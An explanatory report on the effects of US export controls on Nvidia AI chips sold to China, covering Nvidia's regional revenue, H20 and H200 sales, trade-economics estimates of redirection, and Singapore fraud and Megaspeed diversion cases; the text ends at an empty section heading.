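Nvidia's *Segment Information* gives annual revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and the company's quarterly reports allow a finer breakdown from 2025. The figures cover every product, including gaming chips.

| Period | Revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong ($ billion) | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
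| February 2023 – January 2024 | 12.3 | 20% |
| February 2024 – January 2025 | 25.0 | 19% |
| February – April 2025 | 9.7 | 22% |
| May – July 2025 | 4.0 | 9% |
| August 2025 – January 2026 | 6.0 | 5% |
| February – April 2026 | 4.6 | 6% |
| May – July 2026 | 7.9 | 8% |

Revenue fell by $5.7 billion between the February–April and May–July quarters of 2025, and lost H20 sales accounted for $4.6 billion of that. Revenue from Chinese customers for the full year to January 2026 was only 21% lower than in the year before, because nearly half of it came in the first three months, before the drop.

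The headquarters figures also leave out some Chinese purchases. When a Chinese company buys servers from a Taiwanese assembler, Nvidia counts its revenue from the sale under Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies in the year to January 2026. The other 24% came from customers elsewhere, possibly including some in China.

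Nvidia's older accounting method, which classified sales by billing address, gives some indication of offshore purchasing. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) lists $10.3 billion billed to China in the year to January 2024 and $17.1 billion in the following year. Subtracting these from the headquarters figures leaves $2.0 billion and then $7.9 billion in sales to Chinese companies through billing addresses outside China. These sales roughly quadrupled after the October 2023 rule.

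These are net differences, since some foreign companies also had Nvidia bill them in China. The growth still suggests that Chinese companies moved more of their buying offshore, which is consistent with redirection. But the evidence is indirect because neither accounting method shows where the hardware went.

### The H200 in 2026

The January 2026 rule let Nvidia apply to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak computing speed. By then, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over two million H200s. IFP estimated that the rule's volume cap would allow exports of roughly 787,000 to one million.

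Very few of the H200 licences led to sales. Nvidia earned nothing from H200s in China between February and April, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia's Blockbuster Sales Growth*. In the next three months, they brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia said Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it had licences for, and it took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments.

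Sales then rose to $2.4 billion between August and October, about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. This figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, including the H20, so H200 sales alone may have been lower (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

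At the reported price of about $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. Adding the most Nvidia could have sold in the previous quarter gives an upper limit of about 120,000 from February to October, or between an eighth and a sixth of what IFP thought the cap would allow. Reports from buyers are consistent with these estimates. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained around 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. If all ten companies that Washington had approved as customers had received that many, the total would be 100,000.

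The same report describes about 600,000 more H200s stored in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the number is too high. If they entered Hong Kong as ordinary imports, combined customs figures for China and Hong Kong would rise enormously before any mainland company had used the chips.

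Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers nearly doubled in a year, to $7.9 billion in May–July 2026. Less than $0.9 billion of that came from Hopper chips, including the H200, which leaves at least $7.0 billion from other products. Gaming hardware alone could not plausibly account for the rest, because China would have had to buy 97% of everything Nvidia sold worldwide outside data centres that quarter ($7.2 billion). Some of the $7.0 billion is therefore almost certainly data-centre equipment, perhaps networking products and less powerful chips sold in China, or servers that companies with Chinese headquarters bought for use or resale elsewhere. Nvidia does not publish the split. Only the servers delivered abroad could be a sign of redirection, and even they could be for customers with no connection to China.

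### Computing power per dollar

Direct sales in dollars were higher in 2024 than in 2023, but the computing power that came with them was probably lower. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch and its restriction. These chips added up to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so Chinese buyers paid

$18 billion ÷ 220,000 = about $82,000 per H100-equivalent.

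Customers outside China paid roughly $25,000 for an H100. Epoch AI gets that price from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who said the company had sold four million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion. His figures are round, and Epoch AI's own model suggests an average closer to $30,000. A Chinese company that bought H20s therefore paid about three times as much for the same peak speed.

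The next table shows the same calculation for the other chips. The H200 price comes from IFP, and the other prices come from Epoch AI. Where the sources give a range, the table uses a figure near the middle.

| Chip | Approximate price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800, sold in China in 2023 | $10,000 | 0.32 | $32,000 | 32,000 |
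| H800, sold in China in 2023 | $30,000 | 1.0 | $30,000 | 33,000 |
| H20, sold in China in 2024–25 | $12,200 | 0.15 | $82,000 | 12,000 |
| H200, offered to China in 2026 | $27,000 | 1.0 | $27,000 | 37,000 |
| H100, sold elsewhere | $25,000 | 1.0 | $25,000 | 40,000 |
| B200, sold elsewhere | $35,000 | 2.3 | $15,000 | 65,000 |

Chinese buyers paid no large premium for computing power until late 2023. When they switched from the H800 to the H20, the price of an H100-equivalent rose by a factor of about 2.7. If their spending on Nvidia's chips had grown by 70% between 2023 and 2024, in line with China's imports under the three customs codes, the computing power they added each year would still have fallen by more than a third. Meanwhile, customers elsewhere were moving to the B200, which offers over five times as much peak speed per dollar as the H20.

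The recovery of Nvidia's Chinese revenue in 2024 is poor evidence that the October 2023 rule failed, because the money bought far less computing power than H100s would have provided. Chinese companies spent $18 billion on H20s and got the equivalent of 220,000 H100s. The same money would have bought 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or 600,000 at $30,000. The difference is what they lost on that spending, but it doesn't measure the rule's total effect, since they might have spent more or less if they had been free to choose.

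A good objection to all this is that H100-equivalents leave out the H20's fast memory. A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory each time. A chip serving only a few users spends most of its time waiting for data, so its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor. Nvidia's specifications list about 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20 and about 3.35 for the H100.

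The comparison reverses for bandwidth, which cost about $3,000 per terabyte per second on an H20 and $7,500 on an H100. The roughly 1.5 million H20s behind Epoch AI's estimate had as much bandwidth as 1.75 million H100s, eight times the figure of 220,000.

Few buyers would have benefited to that extent. A company with many users can process their requests together, so the chip reads the parameters once for the whole group and its arithmetic speed becomes the limit again. Arithmetic speed is also the limit when a model processes a long document, and even more so in training. The H20 was an expensive substitute for the H800 for a company that trained large models, but a company that mainly ran finished models may have lost little or even gained.

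## How can the effect of the controls be separated from the AI boom?

Economists can separate the effect of the controls from the part of the AI boom shared by all countries by comparing exports to China with exports of the same goods elsewhere. Accounting for faster growth in some countries than in others is much harder, and none of the main trade studies has managed it for AI chips. The broadest study suggests that American chip exports to China fell by about a fifth, but that estimate is very uncertain and the study leaves out AI servers. Its clearest evidence of redirected trade is for chipmaking machines.

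### Difference-in-differences

A **difference-in-differences** estimate compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Imports around the H20 restriction make a simple example. Between May–July 2024 and the same months of 2025, imports under the three computer codes grew by 23% in China and Hong Kong and by 51% in the rest of the world. If China's imports would otherwise have kept pace, the effect of the restriction was

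1.23 ÷ 1.51 − 1 = −19%.

A plain before-and-after comparison would have shown only the growth of 23% and missed the effect altogether.

The same calculation for the October 2023 rule gives 1.69 ÷ 1.54 − 1 = +10%, which would mean that the strictest rule BIS had issued by then raised China's imports by a tenth. This is implausible for AI chips, and the increase probably reflects growing Chinese demand for the other equipment under the same codes.

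The method gives the right answer only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule, buyers did not react before the date the researcher treats as the start, and the rule did not affect the comparison group.

The AI boom makes the assumption of parallel trends doubtful, because American technology companies bought AI servers on a huge scale in 2024 and 2025. The −19% exaggerates the effect of the H20 restriction if Chinese companies would have increased their spending more slowly than American ones even with free access to Nvidia's chips, and understates it if they would have increased it faster.

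An **event study** replaces the single estimate with a separate one for each month, usually measured against the last month before the rule. The estimates for earlier months should be close to zero. If they drift up or down, the groups were not on parallel trends, and the rule cannot explain all of the later gap. The estimates for later months show whether the effect appeared immediately, grew or faded.

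If no single country resembles China closely enough to serve as a comparison, a researcher can build a **synthetic control**, a weighted average of several countries that matches China's past. Suppose a mix of 50% Japan, 30% Germany and 20% India closely tracks China's imports from 2018 to 2022. The same mix after 2022 serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of what China would have imported without the controls.

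This is difficult for AI chips because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after BIS announced its first rule. The years before 2022 therefore provide almost no information about how each country would respond to the boom, no matter how closely the mixture matches them.

### The Poisson trade model

The most detailed study is by Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They add a third comparison to the usual two. Their estimate depends on the change over time, on the difference between China and other destinations, and on the difference between controlled products and other products in the semiconductor supply chain. In the form used for their main results, the equation is

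X_odpt = exp(β × Post_t × China_d × Target_p + A_odp + B_opt + C_odt) × error.

X is the value of exports of product *p* from origin *o* to destination *d* in month *t*. Post, China and Target each equal 1 or 0. Multiplied together, they equal 1 only for exports of a controlled product to China after the rule took effect, so β measures how far those exports departed from the pattern of all the others. A, B and C are **fixed effects**, constants that the model estimates separately for each combination of their subscripts.

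| Fixed effect | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: origin, destination and product | Lasting differences between trade relationships | Japan sells China far more chipmaking machines than it sells Brazil |
| B: origin, product and month | Changes in an exporter's sales of a product that affect all destinations in the same proportion | A new factory in Taiwan, or a worldwide jump in demand for processors |
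| C: origin, destination and month | Changes that affect all products traded between two countries in the same proportion | A weaker yuan, or a recession in China |

The B term accounts for the worldwide part of the AI boom. If demand for Taiwanese processors doubles everywhere, B absorbs the doubling and β stays at zero. But suppose the controls have no effect, and demand doubles in China while it triples in every other country. Sales to China are then a third lower than if they had tripled too, and β includes that shortfall as if the controls had caused it.

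A fourth fixed effect, for each combination of destination, product and month, would account for Chinese demand for each product. Bonnet and colleagues cannot include it because the export controls also vary by destination, product and month, so it would absorb their effect too.

The model is named after its estimation method, Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood. The usual alternative, an ordinary regression on the logarithm of trade, drops every month with no trade, since zero has no logarithm, and gives a flow of $1 million the same weight as one of $1 billion. The Poisson method keeps the zeros and gives large flows more influence, so it is better for studying total trade. The percentage change implied by β is exp(β) − 1, so a β of −0.243 means a 21.6% fall.

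### The Joint Research Centre's results

Bonnet and colleagues applied the model to monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Their data run from January 2017 to August 2024, but the Taiwanese figures stop in June 2024, the Singaporean ones in March 2024 and the South Korean ones in December 2023. Their figures for China include Hong Kong and Macau.

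The 32 product codes consist of two for wafers, 17 for equipment and 13 for chips and other components. The study covers four waves of rules:

| Wave | Chip codes affected | Equipment codes affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020, on goods for military use | 1 | 0 |
| August 2022, on Nvidia's A100, H100 and similar chips | 5 | 0 |
| October 2022 | 11 | 5 |
| November 2023 | 11 | 5 |

The main results combine all four.

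| Exports to China | Poisson estimate | Log regression |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21.6% | −36.1% |
| Equipment from the United States | No significant change | No significant change |
| Chips from the other six exporters | No significant change | No significant change |
| Equipment from the other six exporters | +66.2% | +22.7% |

The American chip result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 39% to no change. The log regression gives a larger and more precise estimate, but it gives a minor component the same weight as processors.

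More importantly, the result doesn't cover AI servers, because the 32 codes include loose processors and memory chips but none of the three computer codes that cover most AI hardware. American export figures would have missed Nvidia's direct shipments from Asia whichever codes the study used. Only five of the 13 chip codes cover integrated circuits and their parts, so at least six of the 11 codes that the study treats as controlled must cover other goods, such as diodes, transistors or solar cells.

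Bonnet and colleagues also convert the fall into an equivalent export tax of 4.3% by dividing it by 5, a standard figure for how strongly trade in manufactured goods responds to cost. The tax is small because it averages a near-ban on a few chips, such as the H100, with no restriction on most of the goods under the same codes.

### Equipment from Europe and Japan

The 66% rise in other countries' equipment exports is worth roughly $11.5 billion a year. This estimate is much more precise than the one for chips. The European Union's exports to China rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%. Taiwan's fell by 38%, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry.

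This is good evidence that Chinese chipmakers bought more from suppliers outside the United States, but the controls probably did not cause all of the increase. China was already building chip factories under long-standing industrial plans, and the original model did not control for its demand for particular machines. When Bonnet and colleagues added a fairly coarse measure of that demand, a fixed effect for China within each four-digit product heading, the estimate fell from 66% to 37%, though it remained highly significant.

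The month-by-month estimates are another reason for caution. Equipment exports to China were slightly lower than expected for the first three months after a rule took effect and rose strongly only from the eighth month. Bonnet and colleagues report that none of the earlier monthly estimates differs significantly from zero, but their table shows one that does, eight months before the rules. Chance alone would produce about one such result among 18.

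A bigger concern is that the baseline month was rather low for equipment. Seven of the nine estimates for earlier months are above it. The average effect over the months after a rule is 22% against that baseline, but only about 10% against the average of the ten months before the rule. The surge from the eighth month onwards is too large for the low baseline to explain.

The equipment result supports redirection in the wider sense that trade moved to other sellers. A Chinese factory that buys a Dutch machine instead of an American one has changed suppliers, but the machine does not pass through a transit country, and it adds no AI chips to China's stock until a Chinese factory uses it to make some. The result therefore has little bearing on whether Nvidia's chips reached China through Malaysia.

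### The test for rerouting

Bonnet and colleagues looked for goods that might be reaching China through South-East Asia. They reran the model with the ten members of ASEAN, the region's economic association, in place of China. If traders were sending controlled goods through these countries, exports to them should have risen after each rule.

American exports of chips and equipment to ASEAN did not change significantly, nor did those to Singapore alone. The other countries' chip exports to ASEAN did not change significantly either, but their equipment exports to ASEAN rose by 21%, or by 36% when the sample also included exports to China.

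The chip result is weak evidence against rerouting. It does not rule out a rise of up to 19% in the other countries' chip exports to ASEAN, and the test does not cover the servers that US prosecutors describe in smuggling cases. The equipment result is equally hard to interpret, because new chip factories in Malaysia and Singapore also need machines. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track goods from ASEAN to China and that the rise in equipment trade does not prove any violation.

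Singapore's chip exports to China, which would include any chips rerouted through Singapore, rose by 37% relative to the comparison group. Malaysia's did not change significantly. Singapore makes and assembles chips as well as trading them, so the increase could consist of its own products, goods passing through, or both.

### Other estimates

Several other economists have used similar methods and reached different answers. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) analyses exports of 672 products from 36 countries. *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024), published in the journal of the Korea Development Institute, uses South Korea's finer, ten-digit product codes.

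Two studies from KIEP, a South Korean government institute for international economics, also report a decline in China's equipment imports. *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and their Implications to Korea* (2023) describes a severe decline, both in regions dominated by Chinese chipmakers and in those dominated by foreign ones. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (Kim, Oh and Kwon, 2024) puts the decline at 32.5%.

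By contrast, the Hitotsubashi University discussion paper *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024) found no fall in controlled exports.

| Study | Trade | Period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet and colleagues | US chips to China | January 2017 – August 2024 | −22% in value |
| Hayakawa | US processors to China | January 2018 – September 2023 | −56% in quantity, −64% in value |
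| Kim and Cho | Korean semiconductors to China | January 2018 – March 2024 | −14% in value; memory chips −32% |
| Kim and colleagues | Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment | After October 2022 | −32.5% |
| Deseatnicov and colleagues | US exports of all controlled products to China | January 2017 – December 2021 | No fall |

The simplest explanation for the Hitotsubashi result, which shows no fall before 2022, is that the data end ten months before the first AI chip rule. They cover a time when the United States mostly restricted sales to particular companies, such as Huawei, so the result cannot contradict a finding about October 2022.

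The study's definition of a controlled product is also very broad. US export rules and customs statistics use different codes, so Deseatnicov and colleagues matched them by hand, with a German government list and with software that compares descriptions. The hand-made match marked 29% of US export codes as controlled, and these accounted for 40% of US exports to China. Yet in 2022 only 0.72% of US exports to China were shipped under a BIS licence.

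If the goods needing a licence made up 0.72% of exports and BIS stopped all of them, exports in the controlled group would fall by about 2% (0.72 ÷ 40), which a study of this kind could easily miss. The true share was probably higher, since the licence figures leave out sales that companies gave up or BIS refused.

Deseatnicov and colleagues suggest a related explanation. American exporters may have stopped selling the restricted items within a product code while Chinese customers bought more of the unrestricted ones, perhaps in case those were restricted next. The study's equation could detect a broad effect, since it estimated that each percentage point of China's import tariffs cut US exports by about 2.9%. However, its main version omits the fixed effect for destination and product, so it mixes the impact of the controls with China's usual preference for some American goods over others.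 A later version includes that term and still shows no fall in exports.

**American processors.** Hayakawa finds a larger effect than Bonnet and colleagues partly because he uses a different comparison. He studies many exporters at once, so he can include a fixed effect for Chinese demand, which Bonnet and colleagues have to leave out. His estimate measures how American processor sales to China changed relative to other countries' sales of the same product to China, so a general drop in Chinese demand for processors doesn't affect it.

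Comparing American sales to China with other countries' sales to China makes the effect look larger when Chinese buyers switch suppliers. If American sales fall from 100 to 60 while other countries' sales rise from 100 to 120, American sales have dropped by half relative to the others, although China receives only 10% fewer processors in total. Studies of equipment that use different comparison groups reach different results. Hayakawa finds that American sales of the main class of chipmaking machines to China fell by 63% after October 2022. Bonnet and colleagues, who compare American exports to China with American exports elsewhere, find no significant fall in equipment exports. The comparison group probably explains only part of this difference, because the studies also cover different products and periods.

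Neither approach works well for AI chips. Comparing suppliers requires a supplier that the rules don't restrict, but the foreign direct product rule restricts advanced chips from Taiwan in the same way as those from the United States.

Kim and Cho found that the price per unit of Korean memory chips exported to China fell by 35% relative to exports elsewhere, while quantities did not clearly change. They conclude that Korean companies kept shipping to China but moved to less advanced products. If so, the quality of China's supply fell, which a count of chips would not show.

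The AI boom could also explain a price gap between Korean memory going to Taiwan and to China. Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that TSMC packages into AI chips. As AI chip production grew, the average price of Korean memory going to Taiwan probably rose. Memory going to China would look cheaper by comparison even if nothing about it had changed. This would exaggerate the effect of the controls unless Korea's product codes fully separate high-bandwidth memory from other memory.

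Finer codes also had limits. About 92% of Korea's semiconductor exports to China fell into some controlled category, so the list of controlled products excluded little of the trade. Kim and Cho could not find customs codes for the two US classifications that cover advanced AI chips and the computers containing them, so they used related entries. They found no significant effect of the October 2023 rule, but had only a few months of data after it.

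### The closest test of AI hardware

Hayakawa also examined Taiwan's exports to China under 8473.30, the code for computer parts that includes graphics cards. He treated September 2022 as the start of the restriction because Nvidia received its letter in late August. From then until September 2023, the quantity that Taiwan sent to China rose by 40% relative to other suppliers' exports, and the value rose by 26%.

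He attributes the increase to the A800 and H800, which fits Nvidia's steady Chinese sales in the first year of controls. But the increase is in a single broad code, and the estimate for value is significant only at the 10% level. The data also stop a month before BIS restricted both chips, so the test covers only the weakest version of the rules.

### Bias from rerouting

If some of the exports to other countries continue to China, difference-in-differences exaggerates the reduction. An invented example shows by how much.

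Suppose that after a rule, exports of a chip to China fall from 100 to 60 while exports to all other countries rise from 100 to 150. The naive estimate is

(60 ÷ 100) ÷ (150 ÷ 100) − 1 = −60%.

Now suppose that 30 of the 150 go on to China. China has really received 90, and the other countries have kept only 120. The corrected estimate is

(90 ÷ 100) ÷ (120 ÷ 100) − 1 = −25%.

The 30 rerouted chips distort the naive estimate twice, because they are missing from China's total and counted in the comparison group's. The example assumes no chips took this route before the rule. The next table shows how the result changes with the number rerouted afterwards.

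| Chips that went on to China | Total reaching China | Total staying elsewhere | Estimated effect on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 150 | −60% |
| 15 | 75 | 135 | −44% |
| 30 | 90 | 120 | −25% |
| 45 | 105 | 105 | 0% |

The same export figures are therefore consistent with anything from a severe reduction in China's access to complete redirection of the trade. In the case with 30 rerouted chips, reduction and redirection were equal. Sales elsewhere, corrected for rerouting, grew by 20%, so China would have received 120 chips without the rule. It received 60 directly and 30 through other countries, and went without the other 30.

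Exports to China's neighbours can also rise because suppliers are looking for new customers, without any goods being rerouted to China. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers’ Exports*, studied Japanese companies that supplied Huawei before the United States restricted it. In 2020 these companies cut their exports to China compared with other Japanese firms in the same industry. They sold more within Japan in 2020 and 2021, and more to other Asian economies in 2021. Hayakawa and Ito think the suppliers were looking for less risky customers. In the example, the same behaviour would mean that few or no chips had been rerouted, although the export figures alone would look much the same.

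### Trends that began before the rules

American chip exports to China began to fall in the second half of 2021, about a year before the AI chip rules, according to Bonnet and colleagues. American exports to other countries stayed fairly steady. If the decline had another cause that continued after 2022, the controls did not cause all of the 22% fall. The published month-by-month check covers only the other exporters, so it can't rule this out for American chips.

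Hayakawa estimated American processor exports month by month. Compared with the period from June 2019 to September 2022, the quantity of processors fell by 56% and the price hardly changed. Compared with September 2022 alone, however, most of the fall in value came from lower prices. So quantities had probably dropped a long way before BIS acted, which would make 56% too high an estimate of the October rule's effect.

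For the other countries' chips, the earlier trends look parallel. Exports to China were about 16% above the expected level in the month when a rule took effect and 36% below it ten months later. These differences roughly cancel out in the average, so the main table shows no change. The timing is consistent with companies rushing to ship chips before the rule applied and then having to comply with it. But China's own chip production was growing quickly in 2023, so Chinese chips replacing imports may explain some of the later fall.

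### Buyers who act early

Stockpiling inflates the change measured by a before-and-after comparison. Difference-in-differences does not fix this, because only Chinese buyers have a reason to hurry. Hayakawa gives an example from the trade in chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on these machines in the summer of 2023, after months of public discussion. Hayakawa first found that the American rule of October 2022 had no significant effect on Dutch machine exports to China. When he allowed for a rush of orders from April 2023, the estimated effect became a fall of 61%. During the rush, Dutch exports were almost four times as high as the model would otherwise predict.

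Some customers rushed to buy equipment before Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, which helps to reconcile the KIEP results with those from the Joint Research Centre. KIEP published its first findings in December 2023, when China's equipment imports were surging to nearly twice their level of a year earlier. Bonnet and colleagues have data up to August 2024, which include the surge. The rush also weakens the case for treating the whole 66% increase as a reaction to American rules.

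The choice of dates causes the same problem for AI chips. Bonnet and colleagues start the fourth wave in November 2023, when the rule formally took effect. They therefore count any rush of orders after BIS published the rule in October as normal trade from before the rule.

### Finding an unaffected comparison group

The AI boom affects almost every possible comparison group for AI chips, and the controls affect many of them too. When chips are scarce, those that China may not buy go to other customers. Suppose a factory makes 100 chips, and a rule cuts China's purchases from 40 to 20 and raises everyone else's from 60 to 80. Even if no chips are smuggled or rerouted, difference-in-differences with the other buyers as the comparison group gives (20 ÷ 40) ÷ (80 ÷ 60) − 1, or −62.5%, when China's purchases actually fell by 50%.

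A 2007 US rule on goods that the Chinese military might use allows a cleaner comparison. BIS first proposed to restrict 77 product categories, then dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. It checks the results with synthetic difference-in-differences, a method that gives more weight to the companies and years that best match the affected group's past.

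Relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' imports of restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5% of their earlier average, and their imports of the same products from all countries fell by 55.4%. Other suppliers did not make up for the loss, so in this case the controls reduced trade much more than they redirected it.

Even here, the two groups differ, because one of BIS's reasons for dropping a product was that China could easily buy it elsewhere. The products that stayed on the list were therefore harder to replace. Customs records also identify only the importer, so a company that began to buy through a Chinese trading firm would seem to have lost its supply.

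AI chips have no equivalent of the 18 dropped products. The A800, H800 and H20, which fall just below BIS's thresholds, can't serve as a comparison because their sales rose as a result of the rules. Nvidia designed them to replace the restricted chips.

Studying a shorter period would reduce the influence of the boom, since worldwide demand changes less in three months than in two years. The sudden H20 restriction of April 2025 suits this approach better than the earlier rules do. But stockpiling can distort short comparisons the most, and China's imports had already jumped the month before the restriction.

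## Were chips sold to Singapore companies sent on to China?

Criminal charges, company accounts and loan documents sometimes show how a particular server got from seller to user, which trade statistics cannot do. Many of these records concern Singapore. Nvidia's accounts first raised suspicion. Singapore's share of the company's revenue rose from 9% in the quarter that ended in October 2022 to 22% two years later, according to TechPowerUp's *US Investigates Possible "Singapore" Loophole in China's Access to NVIDIA GPUs*. In the accounts, that made Singapore Nvidia's second-largest market after the United States.

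Nearly all of the 22% reflects sales billed to Singapore rather than chips shipped there. Better evidence that companies in Singapore sent chips on to China comes from two investigations, one into fraud against server makers and the other into the cloud company Megaspeed. Together they make it plausible that tens of thousands of chips were diverted, but no court has yet ruled on where the chips went.

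### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026). That share, about $23 billion, is based on billing addresses, and Nvidia told reporters that many customers use Singapore offices to buy products destined for the United States and other Western countries (AsiaOne's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws*).

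Tan See Leng, a Singapore trade minister, gave parliament a similar account in February 2025. He said physical deliveries to Singapore came to less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue and went mainly to large companies and the government, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. One per cent of that year's revenue was $1.3 billion, so local use accounts for less than 6% of the Singapore figure.

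These statements show that the chips went somewhere else, but not that they stayed out of China. Chinese companies also have offices in Singapore. That year, they made $7.9 billion in purchases that were billed outside China. If all of those purchases were billed through Singapore, they made up about a third of the Singapore figure.

While the H20 was still legal to sell to China, a Chinese company could have its H20s billed to Singapore and delivered to Shanghai without breaking any rule. Chinese companies' purchases billed to Singapore would therefore not be evidence of diversion. Such purchases came to $1.2 billion between May and July 2025, when Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China, compared with an average of $2.0 billion a quarter in the previous year. The drop suggests that some of the offshore billing was for H20s, although one quarter is weak evidence.

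Singapore's customs figures don't settle the question either. Bonnet and colleagues found a rise in chip exports to China in those figures, but it does not cover servers. The companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singapore market, according to a Ministry of Home Affairs statement in CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). Servers shipped this way may be missing from both the import and re-export figures, so comparing Singapore's trade before and after October 2022 or October 2023 could miss them.

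### The fraud cases

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows multilateral arrangements such as those of the UN Security Council. But lying to a supplier about who will use a server is fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

Singapore's police began investigating in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off and charged three men later that month. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The table is based on The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* and, for the last row, Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* (2026).

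| Companies charged | Allegation | Makers of the servers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Staff falsely said that one of these companies would be the end user | Dell, Supermicro and Asus | November 2023 – February 2025 |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Its controller, Li Ming, falsely said that it would keep the servers and lease them out | Supermicro | November 2023 |
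| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | They acquired 917 servers from Aperia International with reason to believe that these were proceeds of fraud | Dell, Asus and Supermicro | May 2024 – February 2025 |

The first alleged lies date from November 2023, when the second US rule took effect. This timing is consistent with the rule having redirected trade. The cases are still before the courts, and the defendants in the last row are due to appear again on 4 January 2027.

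Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* puts the servers in the original case at $390 million. Epoch AI divides the same total into $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for Li, and converts it into about 15,600 H100s at $25,000 each. That is probably too many, because buyers pay for whole servers. At the $270,000 that Epoch AI cites elsewhere for a server with eight H100s, $390 million would buy about 11,600 chips.

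The true number may be even lower. Fakti values the 917 servers at just over $100 million, or around $110,000 each, which is far too little for an eight-chip H100 machine. Some may have held weaker chips or none, and the authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

To win these cases, prosecutors must show that the accused deceived Dell, Supermicro or Asus, but they don't have to prove that anything reached China. When the first charges came, Singapore's law minister said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that investigators did not know whether they had gone any further (Fortune (2025)). Twenty months later, the police were still trying to find out. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Supermicro gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with the company brought little information.

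A separate US indictment does describe servers being sent on to China. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier, Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Outlook India. The indictment alleges that the buyers used false end-user documents, and that 27 servers worth $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. That is about $280,000 per server, the price of one with eight H100 chips. These are so far only allegations, but the method closely resembles the one in the Singapore charges.

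### Megaspeed's business

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, puts them in data centres in South-East Asia and rents out the computing power. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company, and took its current name in March 2023 under a new managing director, Alice Huang.

Server makers that buy from Nvidia had to show that their customers had three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority owner, according to a Financial Times investigation that NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* summarises. The records requirement gave older companies an advantage. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024 (HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*).

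Megaspeed's ownership matters because the US licence requirement also applies to Chinese-owned companies outside China. On paper, Megaspeed belongs to a Singapore holding company, Swiftdata, whose only shareholder is Megaspeed's chief executive, Tan Yong Pong. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) thinks the ultimate owners may have ties to China. If Megaspeed was controlled by a Chinese parent, its purchases would have broken US rules even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

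At least part of the rental business is real. Megaspeed reported revenue of $294 million in 2024, up from nothing the year before. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Some of the largest contracts involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement that let customers use chips in data centres outside China. At almost $3.5 million each, the systems were probably full racks rather than eight-chip servers.

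The $13.3 billion includes deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment, so it may count the same hardware more than once. The documents do not identify the final users or record any hardware reaching China. They are better evidence of offshore rental than of smuggling.

### The 50,000 missing chips

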